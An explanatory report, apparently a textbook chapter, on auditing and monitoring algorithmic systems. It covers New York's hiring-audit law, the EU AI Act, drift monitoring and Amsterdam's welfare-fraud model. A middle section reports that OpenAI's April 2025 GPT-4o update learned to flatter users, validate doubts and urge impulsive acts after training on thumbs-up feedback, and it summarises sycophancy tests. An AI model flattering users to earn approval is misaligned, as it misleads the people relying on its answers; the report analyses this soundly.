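The argument about who was scored may be strong in court, but it also shows why applicants find it hard to hold anyone accountable. They cannot see which features an employer has switched on, and the records of this belong to Workday and its customers. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

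### Local Law 144 and the impact ratio

New York City has tried to make employers publish such figures without a lawsuit. Its Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, was the first law anywhere to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

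The auditor has to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group

Suppose 900 people apply for jobs and software decides who goes on to an interview.

| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 400 | 200 | 50% | 1.00 |
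| B | 300 | 120 | 40% | 0.80 |
| C | 200 | 70 | 35% | 0.70 |

US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Group C is below 0.8 and group B is exactly at it. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratios but sets no minimum, so an employer can report 0.70 and keep using the tool. The law also does not require ratios for age or disability, so an audit would not have tested the claim that 15,000 people have joined against Workday.

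When a tool gives scores and leaves the employer to set the cut-off, the auditor must calculate the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This measure can hide a large disparity if the employer interviews only people with very high scores, as in the next example.

| | Group A | Group B | Impact ratio for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 100 | |
| Scored above the median | 50 | 50 | 1.00 |
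| Scored above the employer's cut-off | 20 | 5 | 0.25 |

The published ratio would be 1.00, although applicants from group A are four times as likely to get an interview.

### What the law leaves to the employer

The employer also decides whether the law applies, through how it uses the tool. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. If two employers combine the same model with a recruiter's rating, and one gives the model 60 per cent of the weight while the other gives it 40 per cent, only the first needs an audit.

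*Null Compliance* (2024) describes other gaps. Employers post audits on their own websites, and the city keeps no central collection. An audit can leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Candidates can ask for a different selection process, but the employer must offer one only if another law requires it, for example because of a disability. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the law does not specify whether a violation means one tool, one job advert or one applicant.

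### What employers published

For "Null Compliance", 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers for audits and notices, as a job seeker would. They did this in October and November 2023 and spent up to half an hour on each employer.

| | Employers | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| No jobs open there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
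| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers had posted both an audit and a notice. These numbers do not show how many broke the law, because an employer that had not posted both might not use such a tool, might have decided that the law did not cover its tool, or might have sent notices by email. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. The sample came mainly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the law was only a few months old, so rates elsewhere may differ.

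Of 386 impact ratios in the published audits, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below 0.8, so the published ratios may not mean that most tools are fair. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. Employers have a reason to withhold a bad result, because a discrimination lawsuit that used the audit as evidence could cost far more than the maximum fine, which is about $547,500 a year if each day counts as one violation.

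For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024. The 116 audits, in 44 reports, covered only about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500. In 53 per cent of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This is closer than it looks to the result in "Null Compliance", where nine of 386 ratios were below 0.8. Those reports contained about 30 ratios each, so if 2.3 per cent of ratios fell below 0.8 at random, about half of the reports would include at least one. A single low ratio for a small group is therefore weak evidence against a tool.

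Missing data make the ratios less certain still. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex, and the law leaves these people out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how far this could move each result by assuming that everyone with missing data belonged to one group:

selected / (applicants + missing) ≤ selection rate ≤ (selected + missing) / (applicants + missing)

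If another 100 applicants in the first example had not stated their race, group B's selection rate could be anywhere from 30 per cent (120/400) to 55 per cent (220/400), and its impact ratio anywhere from 0.60 to 1.10. In the audits that disclosed how many people had missing data, 70 per cent of ratios could have been below 0.8 on this assumption, which the team accepts is extreme. The figure was 28 per cent when they assumed that applicants with missing data had the same mix of groups as the others.

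Some audits had little connection to the tool's real use. The law allows employers to pool their data, so an employer can post an audit based mostly or entirely on other companies' applicants. If there is too little real data, the auditor can use test data instead. Some test data consisted of random scores, which would give every group a ratio close to 1 even if the tool were biased.

### How the city enforced the law

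The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 mainly by responding to complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review that called the department's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 ineffective. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's helpline with test complaints, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the helpline told one caller to complain to the employer. They write for DCI Consulting, a firm that carries out the bias audits that the law requires.

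The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies. The department had not used its own enforcement manual or consulted the city's technology office.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, including better handling of complaints. It refused to look for offenders without a complaint or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. "Null Compliance" says the law gives the department no power to search proactively, while the Comptroller says it can. As long as the department waits for complaints, enforcement depends on applicants who often do not know that a tool scored them. The city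 has since ordered a study of how such tools affect employees, under New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026).

### The EU AI Act's duties by stage

Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers, although most of them rent their tools from developers that hold the model and its training data. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers both employers and developers. Its high-risk category includes software for filtering job applications, evaluating candidates and scoring credit. The table lists the main duties by stage.

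| Stage | Developer | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to build | Avoid banned uses, such as most software that infers emotions at work; assess and reduce risks | |
| Problem formulation | State the intended purpose; record what the data are supposed to measure | |
| Data collection | Use relevant, sufficiently representative data; record where they came from | |
| Data preparation | Document labelling and cleaning; look for gaps and possible bias | |
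| Training | Document the design choices and the reasons for them | |
| Evaluation | Test against measures chosen in advance; declare the system's accuracy; make it resilient to errors | |
| Deployment | Supply instructions; make human oversight possible; build in automatic logs | Follow the instructions; give trained staff the authority to overrule the system; check input data under its control; inform the people affected |
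| Monitoring | Track performance after sale; correct faults; report serious incidents | Watch for problems and report them to the developer; keep logs for at least six months |

Under the Act, a deployer takes on the developer's duties if it changes a system's purpose and so makes the system high-risk. If an employer bought a general text-ranking program and used it to rank job applicants, the employer, rather than the seller, would be responsible for testing it for hiring. An applicant significantly affected by a rejection can ask the employer to explain the system's role in the decision. The Act also allows developers, under strict conditions, to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect bias, which could help with the kind of missing data found in the New York audits.

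Under the Act, developers of hiring software check their own compliance before sale and don't need an outside audit. National authorities can inspect the documents later. Fines for breaking the duties in the table, apart from the bans, can reach €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment in 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The bans have applied since February 2025. Nobody knows yet whether the high-risk duties will make hiring fairer.

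Recent laws in three American states apply only to developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, and aim to prevent catastrophes rather than unfair decisions about individuals. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires these developers to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 has the strongest requirement for outside checks, with annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). None of these laws would give an applicant rejected by hiring software a new right to an explanation.

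### Arguments for and against mandatory audits

The main argument for compulsory audits is that applicants cannot test a tool themselves and companies have little reason to publish bad results. Publicity can push companies to improve, as it seems to have done with the face analysis companies that the Gender Shades audit named.

Even a weakly enforced law can change what employers do. Some New York employers have stopped using automated hiring tools, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Whether applicants benefit depends on what replaces the tools, since recruiters can be biased too and no law requires employers to publish bias audits of their recruiters.

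Cost is one objection to thorough audits. A Local Law 144 audit needs little more than counts of applicants by group, but a deeper investigation, such as the review of Upstart's lending model, can take years. More than 11,500 organisations use Workday's software, and it would be wasteful for each to pay for a separate study of the same features. The developer could instead pay for one thorough test of the model, and each employer could report selection rates at its own cut-off, since testing only the model would miss disparities that come from an employer's settings.

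Auditors also need access to the model, which the developer usually has. In New York the employer hires the auditor, and the law does not specify what the auditor may see. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the city's rules also leave the auditor to decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list the law's data requirements and the reliability of the data among the problems they met while building audit software at the firm Eticas. Gerchick and colleagues suggest letting auditors run any test they like through a remote connection, so the developer does not have to hand over the model.

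Critics also fear that a poor audit will reassure people more than no audit would. One developer claimed that an audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", but the published version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor passed tools even when most applicants' race or sex was unknown, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. Clients may have chosen not to publish failed audits, so this doesn't prove the auditor was lenient.

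Auditors chosen and paid by the companies they audit can lose business by reporting bad results. The best evidence on this problem comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of their readings. These auditors reported more honestly, and the factories then cut their pollution. The experiment made these changes together, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the method of payment. A city could copy the whole arrangement by charging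 employers a fee, assigning the auditors itself and publishing every report.

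## Updates and monitoring: the GPT-4o release that OpenAI withdrew

An annual audit like the one New York requires covers a model as it was on the day of the test, and the developer may replace that model long before the next audit. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in the model's first year in ChatGPT, each involving further training. In April 2025 it withdrew an update within days because the new version's responses flattered users.

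Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes as seeking human approval with answers that look better without being better. The withdrawn version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published a few days earlier, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

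### How thumbs-ups entered the training

To update the model, OpenAI first fine-tunes it on examples of ideal answers. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the higher-rated answers more likely. The rating combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. What the model learns depends on which signals OpenAI includes and how much weight it gives each one.

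The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, brought in fresher data, and changed how the model used memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and did not measure how much each change contributed.

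Changes that are harmless separately can do damage together. Suppose a user shows a chatbot a weak business plan, and the chatbot can either answer candidly or flatter the user.

| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the main signal | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Score on user approval | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total if approval has 20% of the weight | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| Total if approval has 40% of the weight | 0.68 | 0.72 |

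If one change gives user approval 20 per cent of the weight, the candid answer still scores higher than the flattering one, but a second change that adds another 20 per cent reverses the order.

A thumbs-up is a proxy for a good answer, and people usually click it before acting on the advice. In its shorter account, OpenAI says the update went wrong because the company focused too much on this kind of short-term feedback.

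### The tests before release

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots.

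Experienced staff at OpenAI also talk to each new model, a step the company informally calls a "vibe check". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI released the update despite these concerns because the trial users had responded well. The software developer Simon Willison considers this decision the biggest mistake in the episode.

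The A/B test was a poor check on this update because it counted, among other things, thumbs-ups, which the new training had rewarded the model for earning. A good result could therefore have come from either better answers or more flattering ones. Judging hospital software by how well it predicts spending has the same weakness.

### Withdrawal and new rules

The update reached users on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday, usage data and user feedback had made the problem clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation, which reduced much of the flattery. A new prompt could not fully undo the update because, as Interconnects points out, OpenAI had also changed the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. On Monday OpenAI began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

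OpenAI had not announced the update in advance, because it expected the change to be subtle, so users who noticed a difference had little information about what had changed. The company has since promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It also said that it would test for sycophancy before each release, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and block a release over bad behaviour even when the evidence is only qualitative. Outsiders cannot enforce these promises, and the American state laws on reporting AI incidents are aimed at catastrophes rather than problems like sycophancy.

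### Flattery in newer models

OpenAI did measure sycophancy when it released GPT-5 in August 2025. On a fixed set of messages, the main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, against 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early tests with real users, sycophancy fell by 69 per cent among free users and 75 per cent among paying ones. *GPT-5s are alive*, a commentary that quotes these results, welcomes the improvement but warns that training against obvious flattery may produce a subtler kind that users don't notice. User approval also remained part of the system, because the program that chooses which model answers each question learns continuously from signals that include users' preferences, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025).

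Flattery does not seem to be increasing across the industry. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 models from 17 companies and found no upward trend over time. They also ran an experiment in which 1,500 people made decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, with or without a chatbot. The standard chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the choice the user was already leaning towards.

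Even so, chatting with it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82 per cent had expected the opposite. Opinions probably converged because the chatbot gave people useful information along with the flattery, and they allowed for its bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to flatter more, opinions converged less, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable. More flattery therefore does not always win more approval, though participants were mostly making economic decisions, and people in emotional distress may respond differently.

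A single opening message also cannot show whether a model gives in when a user keeps pressing. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) tested eight recent models in 500 scenarios, with a language model playing a user who pressed for agreement over five messages. A second language model judged whether the tested model's position followed the evidence and, separately, whether the model acknowledged the user's feelings. Under sustained pressure, the models gave in to the user or, when told to put accuracy first, became cold and dismissive. The scenarios are probably harder than everyday conversations, because Pulipaka and colleagues wrote two versions of each and, where possible, kept one that another model had failed.

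### Three faults that degraded Claude's answers

A chatbot's answers can get worse even if its developer doesn't change the model's weights. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published in September 2025, describes three faults in the systems that run its Claude models.

| Fault | Began | Models affected | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | Servers set up for very long inputs handled short ones, with worse answers | From 4 September |
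| Servers had the wrong settings | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious errors in code | By 2 September |
| A compiler, which translates code for the chips, had a bug | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The software sometimes dropped the most probable next token | 4 to 12 September |

The compiler bug shows how this can happen with the same weights. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and other software then picks one of the most likely. Suppose the probabilities are 0.90 for "Paris", 0.06 for "Lyon" and 0.04 for "Rome". If the software drops "Paris" by mistake, it will pick "Lyon" 60 per cent of the time.

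To save time, Anthropic's software used an approximate method to find the most likely tokens, and the bug sometimes made that method return completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the problem. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause.

### Why Anthropic was slow to find the faults

Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic did not start investigating until late that month. Its public incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), reported on 12 September that the company had identified the causes.

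One reason for the delay is that the routing fault at first affected only 0.8 per cent of requests to Sonnet 4. If a misrouted answer was 20 percentage points less likely to be correct, average accuracy would have fallen by 0.16 points. That is too small a change to detect with a 500-question test, where a score of 80 per cent has a standard error of about 1.8 points. On 29 August a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic between servers made the fault worse, and in the worst hour it affected 16 per cent of requests. On the same assumption, accuracy would have fallen by 3.2 points, which a single run of the test could still miss.

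Individual users could have a much worse experience than average. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. The system tended to send follow-up messages to the same server, so some people got a series of bad answers while others noticed nothing. The complaints seemed to contradict one another because the three faults caused different symptoms on different platforms.

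Anthropic also says its tests missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with that day's traffic change. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run quality checks continuously on the live system.

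A similar episode followed within months. Nolan (2026) reported complaints about Claude in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* on 14 April, nine days before Anthropic explained them. Anthropic traced the complaints to three product changes in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. In March, it reduced how much Claude Code reasons by default. Later that month, a bug made Claude Code discard Claude's earlier reasoning after every message in some sessions, instead of only once. In April, Anthropic added an instruction to keep answers short.

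The instruction passed several weeks of internal testing. Engineers found a 3 per cent drop on one test only when they ran a broader set during the investigation. The bug was hard to reproduce partly because Anthropic was running an unrelated experiment on its internal version. The company now wants more of its staff to use exactly the same version as the public. These faults were in the product built around the model, so quality checks on the model alone would not have caught them.

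### Drift in ordinary predictive models

A loan model is easier to monitor than a chatbot because the bank eventually learns whether each loan was repaid. That can take years, so in the meantime the bank usually monitors the model's inputs. Engineers use the word drift for distribution shift that develops while a model is in use. In covariate drift the features change, and in concept drift the risk associated with the same features changes. Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde (2026), in *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production*, reviewed 44 studies of how teams put responsible AI into practice. They note that a model's performance can decline while ordinary system measures, such as processor and memory use, stay normal.

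A common measure of covariate drift is the population stability index (PSI). An analyst divides a feature into categories and compares each category's share of the original data, p, with its current share, q:

PSI = Σ (q − p) × ln(q/p)

Suppose half the applicants in the bank's original data were under 30, and 70 per cent are now. The younger group contributes 0.2 × ln(1.4), or 0.067, and the older group contributes −0.2 × ln(0.6), or 0.102, so the index is about 0.17. It is 0 when nothing has changed, and a rise in one group's share cannot cancel out a fall in another's, because both add to the index. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 needs no action and one above 0.25 is a large shift. However, with ten categories and only 100 new applicants, chance alone produces an average value of about 0.09.

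The index measures how much the applicants have changed, not whether the model has become worse. In the next table, the bank's model predicts that 15 per cent of borrowers under 30 and 5 per cent of older borrowers will default. In this simplified example, the bank lends to everyone.

| | Under 30 | PSI | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 50% | 0 | 10% | 10% |
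| After the bank advertises to students | 70% | 0.17 | 12% | 12% |
| After rents rise for young borrowers | 50% | 0 | 10% | 15% |

The advertising campaign may set off an alarm even though the model is as accurate as before. After rents rise, the applicants look the same and the index stays at 0, but 25 per cent of the younger borrowers default instead of 15 per cent. This is concept drift, and the bank can detect it only from outcomes. It could compare early outcomes, such as missed first payments, with the predictions for each age group.

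### Predictions that shape the next data

Outcome data can also mislead when the model influences which outcomes get recorded. Predictive policing software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. Suppose two districts each have 100 crimes a month, but police have patrolled district A more, so their records show 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. The software sends 60 per cent of patrols to A. If officers record crimes in proportion to the time they spend in each district, next month's records will again show 60 and 40.

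This is a feedback loop. The forecast appears correct and the PSI is 0, while people in district A face more stops and arrests than people in B for the same amount of crime. If the software sent every patrol to the district with more recorded crime, B would disappear from the patrol records. Crime reports from residents weaken the loop. Police could also send some patrols to randomly chosen places, as the IRS does with some of its audits.

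### What goes wrong in running AI services

Studies of production incidents (faults in systems already in use) show how often companies find problems before their customers do. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) analysed incidents at Microsoft and examined the causes of a smaller set of serious ones. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) covered serious incidents, also at Microsoft, in a platform that runs AI models for customers. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) collected incidents from systems that combine several components, such as a search tool and a language model.

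| | Sample | Main causes | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Incidents from June 2020 to February 2024 | Infrastructure 27.2%, configuration 24.5%, code bugs 21.5% | People reported 38.3% of incidents |
| Ranganathan and colleagues | 156 incidents, April to June 2025 | Software that runs the models 60%, infrastructure 20%, model configuration 16% | Monitors caught about 74% |
| Paul and Nandy | 150 incidents, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies | Retrieval 25.3%, generation 20.7%, tools 19.3% | Silent faults took 4.2 days on average, crashes 12 minutes |

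In Microsoft's other cloud services, people reported only 13.7 per cent of incidents, and monitors detected the rest. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference partly to how new the generative AI services were, with nearly half still in development or preview. Many of their monitors were also adapted from ones designed for other kinds of service. Monitors easily detect when a server stops responding, but users were often the ones who reported bad answers. Invalid output, which included poor answers and faulty content filters, was the main symptom in 14.5 per cent of the serious incidents.

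The second study covers only serious incidents on one platform, so its 74 per cent figure does not show that monitoring has improved. About 74 per cent of those incidents also produced a general server error, which is easy to detect automatically. By the study's breakdown, misconfigured models that gave invalid output caused only about five of the 156 incidents. If monitors rarely detect bad answers, such faults may be missing from the data.

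Paul and Nandy found that in 51 per cent of their incidents, the system kept producing wrong output while passing all its health checks. In one company, a scheduled job rebuilt a search index with a new model for comparing texts, but the search tool kept using the old model for users' questions. It still returned the usual number of documents, many of them irrelevant, and the language model wrote fluent answers from them. Nobody investigated until a user complained nine days later. A check on how closely the documents matched the question could have caught this. When Paul and Nandy deliberately introduced faults, quality checks between components caught 73 per cent of silent failures, though they tested the checks on only one system.

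The average of 4.2 days is probably too low for silent faults in general, because the sample contains only incidents that somebody noticed and explained. The sample also heavily over-represents users of two popular open-source toolkits, and its company incidents came from a few organisations.

### Correct once and correct every time

Even a language model with no fault may answer a question correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* with 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. They tested 18 models and counted a family as solved only if a model answered all four variants correctly on each of four tries, or 16 times in all.

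The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent of questions correctly on a single try, but on average they solved only 85.8 per cent of families. All five could find the right answers when allowed several tries, so their remaining problem was consistency rather than ability. A model with 97 per cent accuracy and independent errors would get all 16 answers right only 61 per cent of the time. The actual figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Of all wrong answers, 73 per cent involved visual perception. The team built the set from questions that at least one model had got wrong, so these models should do better on easy questions in general.

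A wrong answer to a test question may therefore be a new fault or one of the model's usual errors. To tell which, a developer first has to ask each question many times while the system is working properly and record how often the model fails it. Repetition also helps to find intermittent faults. Under Anthropic's compiler bug, the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. If a fault affects 0.8 per cent of requests, as the routing error did at first, a daily check of 100 questions would miss it on about 45 per cent of days.

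## Fairness measures at every stage: Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

From about 2018 to 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model to choose which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consulting firm Accenture built it, and Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that it was trained on 12,707 past investigations. Its 315 variables included age, sex, spoken Dutch, number of children and caseworkers' opinions of a person's character. The city investigated roughly the tenth of recipients with the highest scores. Rotterdam admitted that it had never tested whether the model flagged vulnerable groups too often, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. When journalists ran the model, it ranked young migrant mothers with money troubles and little Dutch among the highest risks. The city's own audit documents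 suggested that the model was little better than picking people at random. Rotterdam abandoned it after the journalists published their findings in 2023. *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) argues that officials could have spotted the bias before launch by reading the list of variables, almost none of which had a direct causal link to fraud.

Amsterdam set out to avoid these faults. In 2019 it began designing Smart Check, a model to screen new welfare applications. The city gave Lighthouse Reports the model's code and documents on request. Data protection law stopped the city from sharing applicants' records, so officials ran the journalists' tests themselves and sent back the totals. In *The Limits of Ethical AI*, Lighthouse Reports says it believes this arrangement was the first of its kind. Lighthouse published the results in June 2025 with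 MIT Technology Review and the newspaper *Trouw*, in an article that also appeared as the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

| Stage | What Amsterdam did |
|---|---|
| Decision to build | Set aims in advance and consulted experts and welfare recipients |
| Problem formulation | Predicted which applications needed a closer look, not which to refuse |
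| Data collection | Assessed the risks to privacy |
| Data preparation | Left out sex, nationality, age and postcode |
| Training | Chose a type of model that people can inspect, then reweighted the data |
| Evaluation | Compared wrong flags by group and against caseworkers' wrong flags |
| Deployment | Published a register entry and had staff check every flag |
| Monitoring | Ran a short pilot and measured bias again |

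### The aim, the data and the model

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every welfare application and pass suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted its model, Smart Check, to take over the caseworkers' first screening, so that investigators would investigate fewer people but find errors in a larger share of cases. The city predicted savings of €2.4 million a year and hoped to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

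The model predicted whether an application was "investigation-worthy". This target is narrower than fraud and closer to the decision staff had to make, but the city conceded that its labels depended on subjective judgement. The training data came from 3,400 past investigations, which covered only people whom somebody already suspected. More than half of these cases had the label "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 per cent of people in the normal process.

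The model was an explainable boosting machine, which learns a separate contribution for each feature and adds them up. Its 15 features included earlier benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. Suppose an applicant starts at −0.2, earlier benefits add 0.5, a second address adds 0.3 and low assets subtract 0.3. The sum is 0.3, which the logistic function converts to a risk score of 0.57. Smart Check flagged anyone above 0.56, so it would flag this applicant. A caseworker could see that the score would have been 0.50 without the second address. This breakdown helps explain a single case, but it cannot show whether the model wrongly flags one group more often than another.

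### The objections of welfare recipients

In late 2021 the city presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups. After three meetings, the council told the city in March 2022 to stop. It argued that only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent, so running everyone's personal data through a model was disproportionate. It also objected to variables such as year of birth.

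The city dropped variables, including age, and continued the project. It wrote on Openresearch.amsterdam that participation played a crucial role in development. That is true of the list of features, but the council that had advised against the whole project had no power to stop it. The elected city council had even less influence at this point, because members first heard of Smart Check in March 2023, the month officials planned to start the pilot.

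Safeguards added later might not have persuaded welfare recipients to accept the model. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research on how benefit recipients view AI in welfare decisions. A hypothetical right of appeal raised their trust only slightly and did not change their basic opposition.

### What the first tests found

In May 2022 the city ran the first version on applications from the previous year. Staff then investigated the flagged cases again, with no consequences for the applicants, to see which flags were justified.

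The city judged fairness by the false positive share, which is the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. It reasoned that groups should bear the burden of needless investigations equally. Lighthouse Reports calculated several measures for the first version, and they do not all show bias in the same direction.

| | Dutch nationals | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of everyone | 34.6% | 53.0% |
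| Wrongly flagged, out of everyone (false positive share) | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of those flagged (false discovery rate) | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the city's measure, the model treated foreign nationals about 30 per cent worse. Among people whose applications were in order, foreign nationals were 70 per cent more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged. The city's measure makes the gap look smaller because a smaller share of the foreign nationals in the test had applications in order. However, flags on Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong, so someone who cared most about that measure (the last row) would have concluded that the model was biased against the Dutch.

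The city also tested its caseworkers the same way, which few organisations do before replacing people with a model. The caseworkers were biased too, but against women and Dutch nationals.

### Reweighting and approval

The team knew the city would cancel the project unless the bias was fixed. It used reweighting, which makes group and outcome independent in the training data. The team gave more weight to investigation-worthy applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western nationality. It did the opposite for applicants who were not investigation-worthy. The team did not try to correct other gaps.

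After reweighting, the false positive shares for Western and non-Western nationals were almost equal, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and foreign nationals had grown. The model also wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and reweighting widened this gap. The city did not notice because its bias analysis had not looked at whether applicants had children.

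Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that correcting for one characteristic does not protect people with a particular combination of characteristics. Suppose a model wrongly flags 5 per cent of Dutch men, 15 per cent of Dutch women, 15 per cent of migrant men and 5 per cent of migrant women. If the four groups are equally large, the rate is 10 per cent for men, women, Dutch people and migrants alike, so testing one characteristic at a time reveals no difference. The totals that the city gave Lighthouse covered each characteristic separately, so they cannot show whether Smart Check had this problem.

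By the time of the pilot, the project had passed many reviews. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry on the model, lists several assessments, including of its effects on data protection and human rights. The city's data protection officer, the Amsterdam Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved it. Such reviews can find an unlawful use of data or a missing procedure, but they depend on the developer's test results for everything else, and by then those results looked good.

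### The live pilot

In the spring and summer of 2023, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 new applications, this time with real consequences. An enforcement employee first checked each flag. If the flag seemed justified, a second employee investigated and a third made the decision.

The pilot reversed both of the main gaps found in the first version.

| | Nationality: wrongly flagged more often | Sex: wrongly flagged more often |
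|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals | Women |
| First version, in testing | Non-Dutch nationals, by 30%; non-Western nationals, almost twice as often as Western ones | Men, by 14% |
| Reweighted version, in testing | Almost no gap between Western and non-Western nationals | Men |
| Reweighted version, in the pilot | Dutch nationals | Women, by 22% |

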